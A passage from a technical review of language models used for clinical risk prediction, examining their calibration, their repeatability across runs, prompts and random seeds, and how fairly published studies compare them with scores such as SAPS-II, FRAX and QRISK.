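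The patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public cancer dataset, and Providence, a private network of 51 American hospitals. The comparison method was random survival forests, which combine many decision trees designed for censored data. The researchers trained a separate forest for each cancer in each cohort and tested both methods on the same patients, 5,010 from MSK-CHORD and 18,208 from Providence.

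GPT-5.6-Sol predicted survival time with errors fairly close to the forests'. Its average error for lung cancer in MSK-CHORD was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the forest, and for pancreatic cancer in Providence it was 2.93 years, against 2.77. It did better than the forest for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD (5.52 years against 6.58), but a prediction with an error that large is of little use to a patient.

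These errors depend partly on the researchers' estimates of when patients would die, because most patients with some cancers were still alive when follow-up ended. GPT-5.6-Sol also had a smaller error for breast cancer in Providence, but more than half of those patients were alive at 20 years, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison.

The language model ranked patients less well than the forest for every cancer in both cohorts. Its best result on survival time was for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where its C-index was 0.75 and the forest's was 0.82.

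The researchers checked calibration with a test called D-calibration. For each patient who died, it uses the predicted chance of surviving to the date of death. If the predictions are right, about a tenth of patients should die while that chance is between 90% and 100%, another tenth while it is between 80% and 90%, and so on. A p-value below 0.05 means the deaths do not fit this pattern.

The paper contradicts itself about the results. Its results section reports that GPT-5.6-Sol failed the test for every cancer in both cohorts, but its discussion describes the model as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The p-values in the supplement show that the results section is right:

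| Cancer | Forest, MSK-CHORD | GPT-5.6-Sol, MSK-CHORD | Forest, Providence | GPT-5.6-Sol, Providence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.33 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Breast | 0.13 | 0.01 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Colorectal | 0.27 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Pancreatic | 0.40 | <0.001 | 0.78 | <0.001 |
| Prostate | 0.08 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

GPT-5.6-Sol failed all ten tests, and the forests failed four. With thousands of patients, the test can detect errors too small to matter. This may be why, in Providence, the forests passed only for the smallest group, the 708 patients with pancreatic cancer. Sample size is a weaker explanation for GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, because it also failed with 622 patients in MSK-CHORD.

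In the survival curves, GPT-5.6-Sol's predictions were fairly accurate for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, then became too pessimistic for nearly all the cancers. Recalibration might correct a consistent error like this, but the researchers did not try it, and it would not improve the model's weaker ranking of patients.

### What recalibration cannot fix

Defenders of language models can reasonably argue that poor calibration is easy to fix. Logistic recalibration requires fitting only two numbers, with no further training of the language model, and it removed most of DIASENTINEL's calibration error. On this view, a model that ranks patients well but is poorly calibrated is nearly ready.

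The recalibration formula is easy to apply, but the outcomes needed to fit it may be hard to collect. A hospital that wants to recalibrate a one-year diabetes risk has to follow its patients for a year, and for a ten-year fracture risk it has to wait ten years unless it has old records. It also needs enough patients. If 30 of 500 patients develop diabetes, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 8%. The slope would be even less certain. Recalibration also removes some of the appeal of a zero-shot model, whose main attraction is that it needs no local data.

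Recalibration can also leave large errors in some groups of patients. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of men and women a 10% risk, but 5% of the men and 15% of the women have the outcome. The average is right, but a formula based only on the stated risk will give both groups the same new number, so it can't correct both errors. SAPS-II still had this problem with overdose patients in France after refitting. Shueh and colleagues have not checked whether DIASENTINEL is equally well calibrated for men and women, and their data did not include age or ethnicity.

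Xu and colleagues studied calibration within diagnoses in 50,380 American intensive-care patients with 17 kinds of diagnosis. Death rates ranged from 1.7% after heart bypass surgery to 22.1% after cardiac arrest. Models adapted to a diagnosis were generally better calibrated for it than models trained and recalibrated on all the patients together. The adapted models were also recalibrated separately for each diagnosis, so the study does not separate the benefit of adapting a model from that of recalibrating it locally. Both methods need enough outcomes in every group, and the researchers had to drop three diagnoses with fewer than 20 deaths.

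Finally, the correction goes out of date, as the SAPS-II formula did. It may need refitting more often for a language model than for a clinical score, because a new model version or a reworded prompt can change the stated risks even when the patients and their care stay the same.

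## Repeatability: whether the same patient gets the same risk

A prognostic model is repeatable if it gives the same risk every time it receives the same patient data. Suppose a language model estimates the risk of death for a woman in intensive care five times and gives 60% each time. Its estimates are repeatable, but if only 20% of patients like her die, they are too high. Another model might give 5%, 35%, 10%, 30% and 20%. Their average, 20%, is correct, but her doctor would probably see only one of the estimates.

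The usual tests can miss poor repeatability. Random errors lower the AUROC and the calibration slope somewhat, but neither measure shows which patients would get a different risk on a second run. To find these patients, researchers have to run the model again and compare each patient's results.

A clinical score is a fixed formula, so a SAPS-II total of 37 always gives a risk of 19.6%, but the people who supply the inputs are less consistent. *Discrepancy Between Clinician and Research Assistant in TIMI Score Calculation (TRIAGED CPU)* examined TIMI, a seven-item score for chest pain, in 501 emergency patients. The treating staff and the researchers calculated the same score for only 213 (42.5%).

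### What can change a language model's answer

One cause of varying answers is the random choice of tokens. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is, and at a temperature of 0 the program always takes the most probable token. Even then, answers can vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A company's server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can affect which one the program chooses, and all the text that follows may be different. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites earlier work that traced part of the variation between supposedly identical runs to this effect.

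Users of a hosted model may not be able to set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of finding personal details in medical notes, used Amazon's Bedrock service, which did not accept a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.8. Even at temperature 0, the number of false detections made by a method based on a Claude Sonnet model varied from 310 to 329 across five runs on the same notes.

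The wording of the prompt and irrelevant details also affect the risk score. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) invented 50 psychiatric patients and had four models score each patient's risk of hospitalisation. One prompt was neutral, and the others stressed logic, human consequences or clinical expertise. The researchers also added as many as 50 facts of little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate. They ran each combination five times and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of random variation between runs.

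GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting values as the researchers added irrelevant facts, whichever prompt they used. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores mostly did not, but the size of their shifts differed greatly between the logical and neutral prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 fell in between. The abstract's claim of an effect "across all models and prompts" is stronger than these results support. The patients were also invented and have no outcomes, so the study cannot show which prompt gave the most accurate scores.

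The order of a patient's findings can also affect a model's answer. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) shuffled the sentences in descriptions of children with possible appendicitis, without changing the facts, and found that the language models' diagnoses were generally weak and variable. In LLMSurvival, the score depends partly on which reference patients are used. When Wei and colleagues tried 100 sets of reference patients, a patient's score typically varied by about 14% of its average.

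### Four prompts for the same 435 patients

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* shows how much a prompt can affect a prognosis for real patients. It used records of 1,451 adults with bleeding in the brain who entered intensive care at three hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers had already trained an XGBoost model on 1,016 of these patients, and they compared it with ChatGPT on the other 435, of whom 86 died in hospital. Both received the same 18 findings from admission, including pupil reactions, coma scale scores and whether the patient needed drugs to support blood pressure.

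The researchers used GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website in March 2026 and asked for each patient's probability of death. They tried a zero-shot prompt, one with examples of earlier patients, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with both examples and reasoning. In the table, patients with a stated risk of at least 50% are flagged as likely to die. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of deaths flagged, and specificity is the share of survivors not flagged.

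| Model or prompt | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% | Specificity at 50% | Balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.581 | 0.951 | 16% |
| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 0.965 | 0.560 | 86% |
| Examples | 0.861 | 0.988 | 0.380 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.649 | 88% |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.895 | 0.671 | 74% |

The AUROC hardly changed between prompts, but the number of false alarms did. At a cut-off of 50%, GPT-5.3 flagged about 216 of the 349 survivors as likely to die when the prompt included only examples, and about 115 when it also asked for reasoning. The similar AUROCs also don't prove that the prompts ranked patients in the same order, since different orders can give the same AUROC.

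The last column gives the cut-off at which sensitivity and specificity are about equal. The paper describes it as the cut-off that maximises their sum, but for three of the four prompts the sum is higher at a cut-off of 50%. The study did not analyse calibration, and its authors caution against reading the results as proof of poor calibration, but their figures allow a rough check. With the zero-shot prompt, about 65 patients who died and 84 who survived had a stated risk of 86% or more. In this group 44% died, so the stated risks were about twice the actual death rate.

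All the examples in the study's prompts were of patients who died, which may have pushed the stated risks up, so the results do not show what a balanced set of examples would do. The researchers submitted all 435 patients in one batch, so the risk given to one patient may have depended on the others in the list. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the difference in specificity between prompts could be ordinary variation between runs.

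No one can repeat the study exactly, because the website did not show which version of the model was running. A company can also replace a model without the user noticing, so a hospital that relied on such a service could find that its patients' predicted risks had changed from one day to the next.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

In the best-known early test, *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) simulated 10,000 patients with the seven TIMI findings and another 10,000 with the findings used by HEART, a similar score. They submitted each set to the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 in five separate sessions. On average, ChatGPT-4's scores followed the published ones closely, with correlations of 0.90 for TIMI and 0.93 for HEART, but they differed from the published score in 45% of TIMI cases and 48% of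 HEART cases.

ChatGPT-4 had trouble scoring on the TIMI and HEART scales, so Heston and Lewis asked for a risk score from 0 to 100 and converted it to those scales afterwards. Because they did not ask for the TIMI or HEART calculation, differences from the actual TIMI and HEART scores are not all errors. The differences between sessions matter more for repeatability, because ChatGPT-4 in effect used a different formula each time. Recent aspirin use, which adds one point in TIMI, added between 0.35 and 0.70 points in four sessions and subtracted 0.35 in the fifth. The scores varied most for patients at medium risk, whose treatment is often hardest to decide.

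The sessions disagreed much more on a third set of 10,000 patients, which had 44 findings from the history and examination but no test results. Among patients with an average score of 4 out of 10, scores from single sessions ranged from 2 to 9. All five sessions agreed on the broad type of diagnosis for only 5% of patients.

Other early results were better. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 put patients in the correct HEART risk group in every run, compared with 81.5% of runs for ChatGPT-3.5. In *Beyond traditional prognostics*, researchers asked AtlasGPT, a chatbot for neurosurgeons, three times about each patient with a burst brain aneurysm. Its answers differed between runs for 3.7% to 8.5% of patients, depending on the outcome.

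These models are now old. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 175 Japanese patients, running each model five times per patient. The researchers processed every patient separately and cleared the conversation each time, so other patients could not affect the answer. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

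ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between runs)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that every run gives a patient the same risk. The ICC was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5, although the researchers could set the temperature to 0 only for GPT-4.1.

Even with an ICC of 0.95, one patient's predicted risk can change noticeably between runs. Suppose the patients' average risks have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs is then 25 × √(0.05 / 0.95), or 5.7 points, and a patient whose average is 40% would usually get between 29% and 51%. With an ICC of 0.91, the range would be about 25% to 55%.

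Both GPT models also tended to underestimate risk. By one measure of overall accuracy, their predictions were little better, or even worse, than giving every patient the average risk. These models were fairly repeatable but poorly calibrated. The same may be true of GPT-5.6-Sol. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that its survival predictions were highly stable across three runs but failed all their calibration tests.

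An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two sets of clinical questions, some of which asked whether a patient would die in intensive care. Only 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the question set and the method, got the same score in all five runs. The standard deviation of the overall score was still at most 0.4 points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

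Results may vary more on open-ended tasks. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a system ten times for each patient and scored its reviews. The gap between a patient's highest and lowest scores averaged 0.55, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent results. The task was to find prescribing problems rather than forecast outcomes, so these results are weak evidence of how much a single stated risk would vary.

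### What a hospital can fix

A hospital that runs a fine-tuned model on its own machines can remove most of these sources of variation. It can keep the weights, prompt and software unchanged, process one patient at a time, and read the risk from the answer token's probability, without random sampling. The same text should then give the same risk, apart from tiny rounding differences if the hardware changes.

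This does not stop the risk from depending on how staff write the record. If a nurse lists the same findings in a different order, the model may give a different risk. This also does not show whether another, equally good round of training would have produced the same risk.

Fine-tuning uses random numbers to order the patients during training and to set the starting values of any new weights, such as those LoRA adds. The computer generates these numbers from a single number called the random seed. Changing the seed gives a slightly different model, even with the same base model, patients and settings.

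### How much the seed matters

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned the T0 language model 40 times on each of several small datasets, changing only the random seed. The 40 models had similar accuracy. The table shows the results for the two medical datasets. A person has a conflicting prediction if any two of the 40 models disagree, and the range is the difference between the highest and lowest of that person's 40 predicted probabilities.

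| Dataset | Training examples | Average accuracy | People with conflicting predictions | Disagreement between two models | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 64 | 71% | 29% | 10% | 31 points |
| Diabetes | 512 | 78% | 16% | 10% | 18 points |
| Heart disease | 64 | 78% | 6% | 2% | 5 points |
| Heart disease | 512 | 82% | 18% | 5% | 19 points |

The share of people with conflicting predictions is high partly because it counts anyone for whom even one of the 40 models gave a different prediction. The disagreement between two models is closer to what a hospital would see if it retrained its model once. That disagreement was 5% to 10% with 512 training examples, which is still large enough to matter. More training data did not reliably reduce it, since disagreement between the heart disease models was higher with 512 examples than with 64.

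Training 40 models is expensive, so Hamman and colleagues also propose a check that needs only one. It makes small random changes to a patient's embedding and calculates

stability = average *f*(*x*ᵢ) − average |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|

where *f*(*x*) is the probability the model gives its chosen answer for the patient, and *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability after each change. A high value means that the model remains confident when the input changes slightly. For heart disease, this tracked the actual disagreement between models much better than the model's own confidence did. For diabetes, it was hardly better. On a hospital readmission dataset, the check rated 20% of predictions as confident but unstable, though the researchers did not retrain the model there to confirm this.

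T0 is an old model, and 512 examples is a small training set. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned another older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on 13 general language tasks. Models trained with different seeds gave the same answer on 68% to 98% of examples, depending on the task. Agreement tended to be higher with more training data, but the relationship was only moderate.

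Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, give the clearest figures for stated risks, though they studied small neural networks rather than language models. They simulated patients whose true risks they knew and trained each model 100 times. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the table gives the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of their predicted risks. The models had almost the same accuracy, about 74%.

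| Model, trained on 5,000 patients | Same patients, new seed | New patients each time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 0 points | 8 points |
| Logistic regression, random step-by-step fitting | 10.5 points | 11 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 7 points | 13 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 9 points | 15 points |

The logistic regression fitted in random steps varied as much between seeds as the neural networks did, so the training method seems to matter as well as model size. Language models are also trained in random steps and could have the same problem, but these figures don't measure how large it would be.

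The last column shows that conventional models also depend on chance. If the developers of a clinical score had recruited different patients, they would have published slightly different weights. The effect is larger in small studies. With 500 training patients, the range was 26 points for the standard logistic regression and 49 for the larger network. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new patients, but for the larger network with 500 patients, the seed's effect was much smaller, at 14 points.

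Such variation is more likely to change a patient's treatment when the predicted risk is close to the treatment cut-off. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* gives the example of a doctor who considers prescribing a statin when the risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. The paper calculates each patient's chance of falling on the other side of the cut-off if the model were rebuilt on resampled data. This chance can be high for someone at 11% and close to zero for someone at 40%. In Miller and Blume's study of heart attack patients, the networks' predictions varied most for those at high risk. Most of these patients were well above the 7% cut-off, so much of the variation would not have changed a decision.

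Developers can reduce the effect of the seed by training several models and averaging their risks. If the models' errors are independent, averaging nine of them cuts a 9-point range to about 3 points, but the hospital has to run nine models for every patient. Using the same seed every time takes less computing and makes the training easier to reproduce, but each patient's risk remains just as arbitrary, because another seed could have produced an equally accurate model that put the patient on the other side of the cut-off.

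## What makes a comparison with a clinical score fair

A hospital that already uses SAPS-II or FRAX has little reason to switch to a language model unless the model predicts better. Claims that it does are often based on a higher AUROC than the score's. But this is weak evidence if the score was calculated from incomplete inputs or less recent data, or was developed to predict a different outcome.

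A fair comparison tests the language model and the clinical score on the same patients, with information from the same point in time, for the same outcome over the same period. The score needs all its inputs, and researchers should recalibrate its predicted risks to the local outcome rate. They should also fit a simple regression to the same data to see how much the language model itself contributes, and report a confidence interval for the difference in performance between the models.

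### The same patients, time and outcome

An AUROC describes how a model performs in one group of patients. FRAX's AUROC for hip fracture was above 0.8 in one cohort and below 0.6 in another, so a new model with an AUROC of 0.75 could look better or worse than FRAX, depending on which cohort's result is used. A difference between a new model's AUROC and a score's published AUROC may therefore reflect differences between the patients.

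Results can differ greatly even within one database. UK Biobank follows about half a million British volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, and three teams have used it to test ten-year predictions of cardiovascular disease. *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 zero-shot. *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2023) built a model with automated machine learning and used GPT-4 only to answer questions about it. *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models* (Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model called AdaCVD. The table compares these models with two American scores, Framingham and ACC/AHA, and the British score QRISK. The figures from Imrie and colleagues are C-indices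 and the rest are AUROCs.

| Study | People | Had the outcome | Framingham | ACC/AHA | QRISK | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 47,468 | 6.6% | 0.728 | 0.733 | – | 0.725 |
| Imrie and colleagues | 407,605 | 4.3% | 0.705 | – | 0.722 | 0.741 |
| Lübeck and colleagues | 467,063 | 7.5% | – | 0.660 | 0.688 | 0.738 |

The ACC/AHA score had an AUROC of 0.733 in one study and 0.660 in another. Each study had thousands of events, so chance cannot explain the gap. The teams chose participants and defined the outcome differently, and they may not have calculated the score in the same way. Lübeck and colleagues write that AdaCVD (0.738) was more accurate than GPT-4 had been in the earlier study (0.725), but the two models were tested on different people and outcomes. The difference of 0.013 between them is also much smaller than the 0.073 difference between the two ACC/AHA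 results.

The prediction time matters because a patient's outlook often becomes clearer after a few days of treatment. *Dynamic APACHE II Score to Predict the Outcome of Intensive Care Unit Patients* (Tian, Yao and colleagues, 2022) calculated APACHE II, an intensive-care score from the 1980s, on seven days for patients in the MIMIC-IV database. The score predicted death in hospital best on day three. If a new model uses three days of data and the score uses only one, the model may perform better because of the extra two days.

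A comparison can also put a score at a disadvantage if it measures outcomes over a different period from the one the score predicts. FRAX accounts for the chance that a patient will die before having a fracture, so it can give a very old man a lower ten-year risk of hip fracture than a younger one. The older man could easily have the higher risk over two or three years. In a study that short, FRAX's ranking would appear wrong, although it may be right over ten years.

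These problems are older than language models. *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barboi, Tzavelis and Muhammad, 2022) reviewed 20 studies that compared machine learning with intensive-care scores. Nine did not define the period in which death had to occur, and only six reported the scores' calibration. Barboi and colleagues also suspect that researchers left out new models that did worse than the scores.

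### Complete inputs

QRISK uses a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Lübeck and colleagues did not have this measure, so they gave everyone the median value, which removes any predictive value it could add to the score. They also cite the original 2007 version of QRISK, whereas Imrie and colleagues tested the newer QRISK3.

AdaCVD's AUROC was 0.050 higher than QRISK's, while the model by Imrie and colleagues had a C-index only 0.019 higher than QRISK3's. The studies differ in other ways, but AdaCVD's larger lead is probably due in part to QRISK being tested at a disadvantage. FRAX can also be put at a disadvantage, because it treats a blank answer as "no".

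### A recalibrated score

A model trained on local patients learns how common the outcome is among them, but a published score reflects the patients its developers studied, perhaps decades ago. Recalibration gives the score the same information about the local outcome rate. A zero-shot model also lacks this information, so researchers should recalibrate both or neither.

Imrie and colleagues recalibrated three scores, including the European score SCORE2. The table gives the ratio of expected to observed events. A ratio of 1 means the score predicted the correct total, and a ratio of 2 means it predicted twice as many events as occurred.

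| Model | C-index | Expected/observed, before | Expected/observed, after | Brier, before | Brier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 0.705 | 2.495 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| SCORE2 | 0.710 | 1.606 | 1.000 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| QRISK3 | 0.722 | 1.941 | 1.000 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| New model | 0.741 | 1.003 | – | 0.041 | – |

About 4.3% of participants had a cardiovascular event, but Framingham's average prediction was about 10.8%. Imrie and colleagues multiplied every predicted risk by the ratio of the observed rate to the average prediction. For Framingham this means dividing by 2.495, so a risk of 20% becomes 8%. This doesn't change the order of the participants, so the C-index stays at 0.705.

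Before Framingham's risks are multiplied by a single number to recalibrate them, the new model looks far better calibrated and has a better Brier score. Afterwards, the two Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, at about 0.041, which is also what predicting 4.3% for everyone would give. Framingham's risks are still slightly too high for low-risk people and too low for the 10% at highest risk.

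The new model still ranked people by risk better than the scores did, with a C-index 0.019 to 0.036 higher. But it used 20 inputs, including blood proteins that none of the scores use, and it was trained on UK Biobank participants. Imrie and colleagues did not refit a simple regression with each score's inputs, so the improvement could come from the extra inputs, the training on UK Biobank participants or the machine-learning method.

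### A refitted regression

*Fracture Risk Prediction in Adults Over 50 Years Old Using DXA* (Qian, Dai and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much a refitted regression can explain. It used no language model to predict fractures, and compared FRAX with conventional models trained on 11,510 New York patients who had had a bone-density scan, 858 of whom later had a fracture. These are almost certainly the patients in Wei and colleagues' fracture cohort, because the counts in the paper's supplement add up to the same totals, 11,522 people and 859 fractures.

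Qian and colleagues tested the finished models on 1,932 patients in Indiana, 180 of whom had a fracture. Cox regression is a standard method for censored data.

| Model | Inputs | C-index in Indiana | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAX, as recorded | FRAX's own | 0.590 | 0.544–0.637 |
| Cox regression | Similar to FRAX's | 0.695 | 0.641–0.749 |
| Cox regression | More diseases, drugs and bone sites | 0.714 | 0.662–0.765 |
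| Gradient-boosted trees | More diseases, drugs and bone sites | 0.725 | 0.675–0.776 |

The trees' C-index was 0.135 higher than FRAX's, but that of a simple regression with inputs similar to FRAX's was already 0.105 higher. If a language model had reached 0.725 here and been compared only with FRAX, the whole 0.135 would have been attributed to the language model.

The gap between FRAX and the regression also has causes other than the choice of weights. Qian and colleagues took FRAX values from old scan reports instead of recalculating them. Doctors may have treated the patients with high values, which would have prevented some of the fractures FRAX predicted. The outcome included broken ankles and lower legs, which FRAX does not predict, and the median follow-up was less than three years. Qian and colleagues acknowledge these mismatches and call FRAX a benchmark "rather than a perfectly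 matched comparator". They did not assess calibration.

The records may also have given the trained models an advantage. In the regression with FRAX-like inputs, a previous fracture multiplied the fracture rate by 6.4, whereas in the first British version of FRAX it roughly doubled a 65-year-old woman's risk. Hospitals often enter a fracture code again at follow-up visits, and the study identified new fractures by codes recorded after the scan. If some of these codes refer to old fractures, a trained model could learn to "predict" them from the patient's history.

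### An interval for the difference

A small lead in AUROC can easily be due to chance. To check this, researchers can draw random samples from the test patients, calculate both models' AUROCs in each sample, and take the difference. The middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval for the lead. Because both models predict outcomes for the same patients, an unusually difficult sample tends to lower both AUROCs, so much of the random variation cancels out in the difference.

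Comparing two models' separate intervals can miss a difference between the models. In Indiana, the intervals for the two Cox regressions overlap almost completely, but Qian and colleagues found a significant difference when they compared the models on the same resampled patients.

A sepsis model shows why the interval is needed. *Guideline Driven LLM Boosts Sepsis Mortality Prediction* describes a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV. The data covered 24,237 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 14.7% of whom died in hospital. The developers added a note to each finding that crossed a threshold in a treatment guideline. For example, they noted that a lactate of 5.6 was above the limit of 4 and meant high risk.

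The fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.850 for gradient-boosted trees. Its AUROC was 0.801 without the guideline notes and 0.706 without fine-tuning. The thresholds in the notes seem to have helped the language model match the trees, which can learn such thresholds from the data.

The developers report that the lead of 0.002 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but this is hard to believe. The test set had 2,424 patients, an estimated 360 of whom died, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.026 either way. For such a small lead to be significant, the random errors in the two AUROCs would need a correlation of about 0.99 or more. Two such different models are unlikely to rank patients that similarly.

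The developers also emphasise accuracy, which was 81.9% for the language model and 77.4% for the best traditional method, but predicting that every patient would survive would have been about 85% accurate. They name SAPS-II and two other scores as benchmarks and conclude that the model outperformed clinical scores, yet their main results compare it only with other machine-learning methods.

### AdaCVD

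The AdaCVD comparison meets more of the conditions than most. Lübeck and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on three quarters of their UK Biobank participants and tested it on about 93,000 others. They first gave it only the usual risk factors, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and trained conventional models on the same inputs.

AdaCVD had an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.727 for PREVENT, a recent American score and the best of the clinical scores tested. With so many test participants, that difference is probably not due to chance. But gradient-boosted trees also reached 0.738, and even the simpler regressions did better than every clinical score. The lead over PREVENT therefore seems to come from training on UK Biobank, not from using a language model. The abstract states that AdaCVD "surpasses" standard machine learning, but the results section describes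 its performance as matching the trees.

AdaCVD's AUROC rose to 0.774 when it was given all the available information, including 43 blood measurements, 36 genetic risk scores, past diagnoses and lifestyle. Lübeck and colleagues do not report how well tree-based models did with the same information, so it is unclear whether the language model used it any better.

The best argument for AdaCVD is its flexibility. A version trained on varying subsets of the inputs did nearly as well as separate models trained for each subset. AdaCVD could also use free-text notes, reaching an AUROC of 0.697 after ten training examples, whereas a language model that had not been trained on UK Biobank's tables needed more than 1,000 to match it. But another language model had written the notes from those tables, so they were probably tidier than a doctor's. Many tree-based models can also handle missing values,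 but the study did not test them on incomplete records.

Lübeck and colleagues also tested AdaCVD on 3,014 people from the American study behind the Framingham score. AdaCVD had an AUROC of 0.687 without further training and matched the score's 0.693 after fine-tuning on about 1,500 of those people. The comparison lacks a baseline of a simple regression fitted to the same 1,500 people.

### GPT-4 and the cardiovascular scores

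Han and colleagues' study is mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is long out of date. It compared GPT-4 with Framingham and ACC/AHA on the same people. In UK Biobank, GPT-4 ranked them about as well as Framingham (0.725 against 0.728, p = 0.12) and slightly less well than ACC/AHA (0.733). Among 5,718 Koreans, 176 of whom had an event, all three had AUROCs of about 0.67. (The paper gives GPT-4's as 0.664 in one place and 0.671 in another.)

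This was a good result for a model with no training on the task, but GPT-4's predicted risks were much too high. Its median prediction in UK Biobank was 18.0%, while only 6.6% of participants had an event. It put 45% of participants in the high-risk group (predicted risk above 20%), and 11.2% of that group had an event.

Han and colleagues did not recalibrate any of the models, which makes their comparison at the 20% cut-off misleading. GPT-4 flagged 76% of the people who had an event, Framingham 50% and ACC/AHA 21%. GPT-4 flagged more of them because it put more people above the cut-off, including 43% of those who did not have an event. ACC/AHA would also have flagged more of the people who had an event if its cut-off had been lower.

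The study also did not compare GPT-4 with a simple regression. GPT-4's AUROC fell only to 0.722 without the blood tests, and to 0.715 when Han and colleagues left out blood pressure and body mass index. GPT-4 probably ranked patients mostly by age, sex and a few other basic facts, and a regression on those alone might have done as well. Its predictions correlated at 0.89 with Framingham's, so it may have learned about such scores from its training text.

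### APACHE II and 70 patients

A 2025 preprint, *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared four language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, with APACHE II on 70 patients from one centre. The models sorted patients into low, intermediate or high risk of dying in hospital, and put more of them in the high-risk group than APACHE II did.

The language models labelled patients "high risk" without giving a probability, so their calibration cannot be checked directly. Fewer patients died in the high-risk groups than APACHE II predicted, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the language models were poorly calibrated. But APACHE II is about 40 years old and may itself predict too many deaths, as SAPS-II does. Recalibrating it to the unit's own death rate would have helped to separate the two explanations, although 70 patients are too few to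 do this well.

The 70 patients are also too few to compare how well the models rank patients by risk. If 20 of them had died, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.93, which covers both mediocre and excellent performance. In one part of the study, the language models also received discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays. This is not leakage, because doctors would have these summaries when making a prediction, but the study had no conventional model that used them.

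### The case for the plain score

A clinical score has advantages that an AUROC does not measure. SAPS-II needs 17 findings that intensive care units usually record anyway, and a doctor can check the total by hand. The sepsis model needed eight high-end graphics processors for fine-tuning alone, and its developers concede that this may be impractical for smaller hospitals.

Established scores also have known weaknesses, such as SAPS-II's errors after drug overdoses and FRAX's in people with diabetes, and doctors can allow for them. A new language model may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found yet because few people have tested it. Researchers have tested the finished SAPS-II in more than a hundred intensive care units, whereas at most seven of the 20 studies that Barboi and colleagues reviewed tested their new models on outside patients.

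Barboi and colleagues note that clinical scores need regular updates, that different staff can calculate different totals for the same patient, and that the scores are less accurate for the sickest patients. A language model could be worth the extra cost and uncertainty if it ranked patients much better than a recalibrated score in several hospitals. An AUROC lead of 0.01 probably would not be enough, especially if a hospital could get most of that gain by refitting a regression with the score's own inputs.

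## A fine-tuned language model against SAPS-II and FRAX

In May 2026, Wei and colleagues published LLMSurvival, a method for fine-tuning a language model on patients whose follow-up may end early. It ranked intensive-care patients better than SAPS-II did, and patients with bone scans better than FRAX did. Wei and colleagues emphasise that these are "established clinical risk scores developed through decades of expert-driven design". The two higher C-indices show that language models beat validated scores only if the scores had a fair test, the gain came from the language model rather than from refitting to local patients, and the gain is too large to be chance.

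### Training on pairs of patients

A censored patient's time to fracture is unknown, so it cannot be used in fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues instead ask which of two patients will have the event first.

That question has an answer whenever one patient has the event while the other is still in follow-up and has not had it. If *T*ᵢ is the time of patient *i*'s event, and *Y*ⱼ is the time of patient *j*'s event or last visit, whichever came first, the pair can be used when

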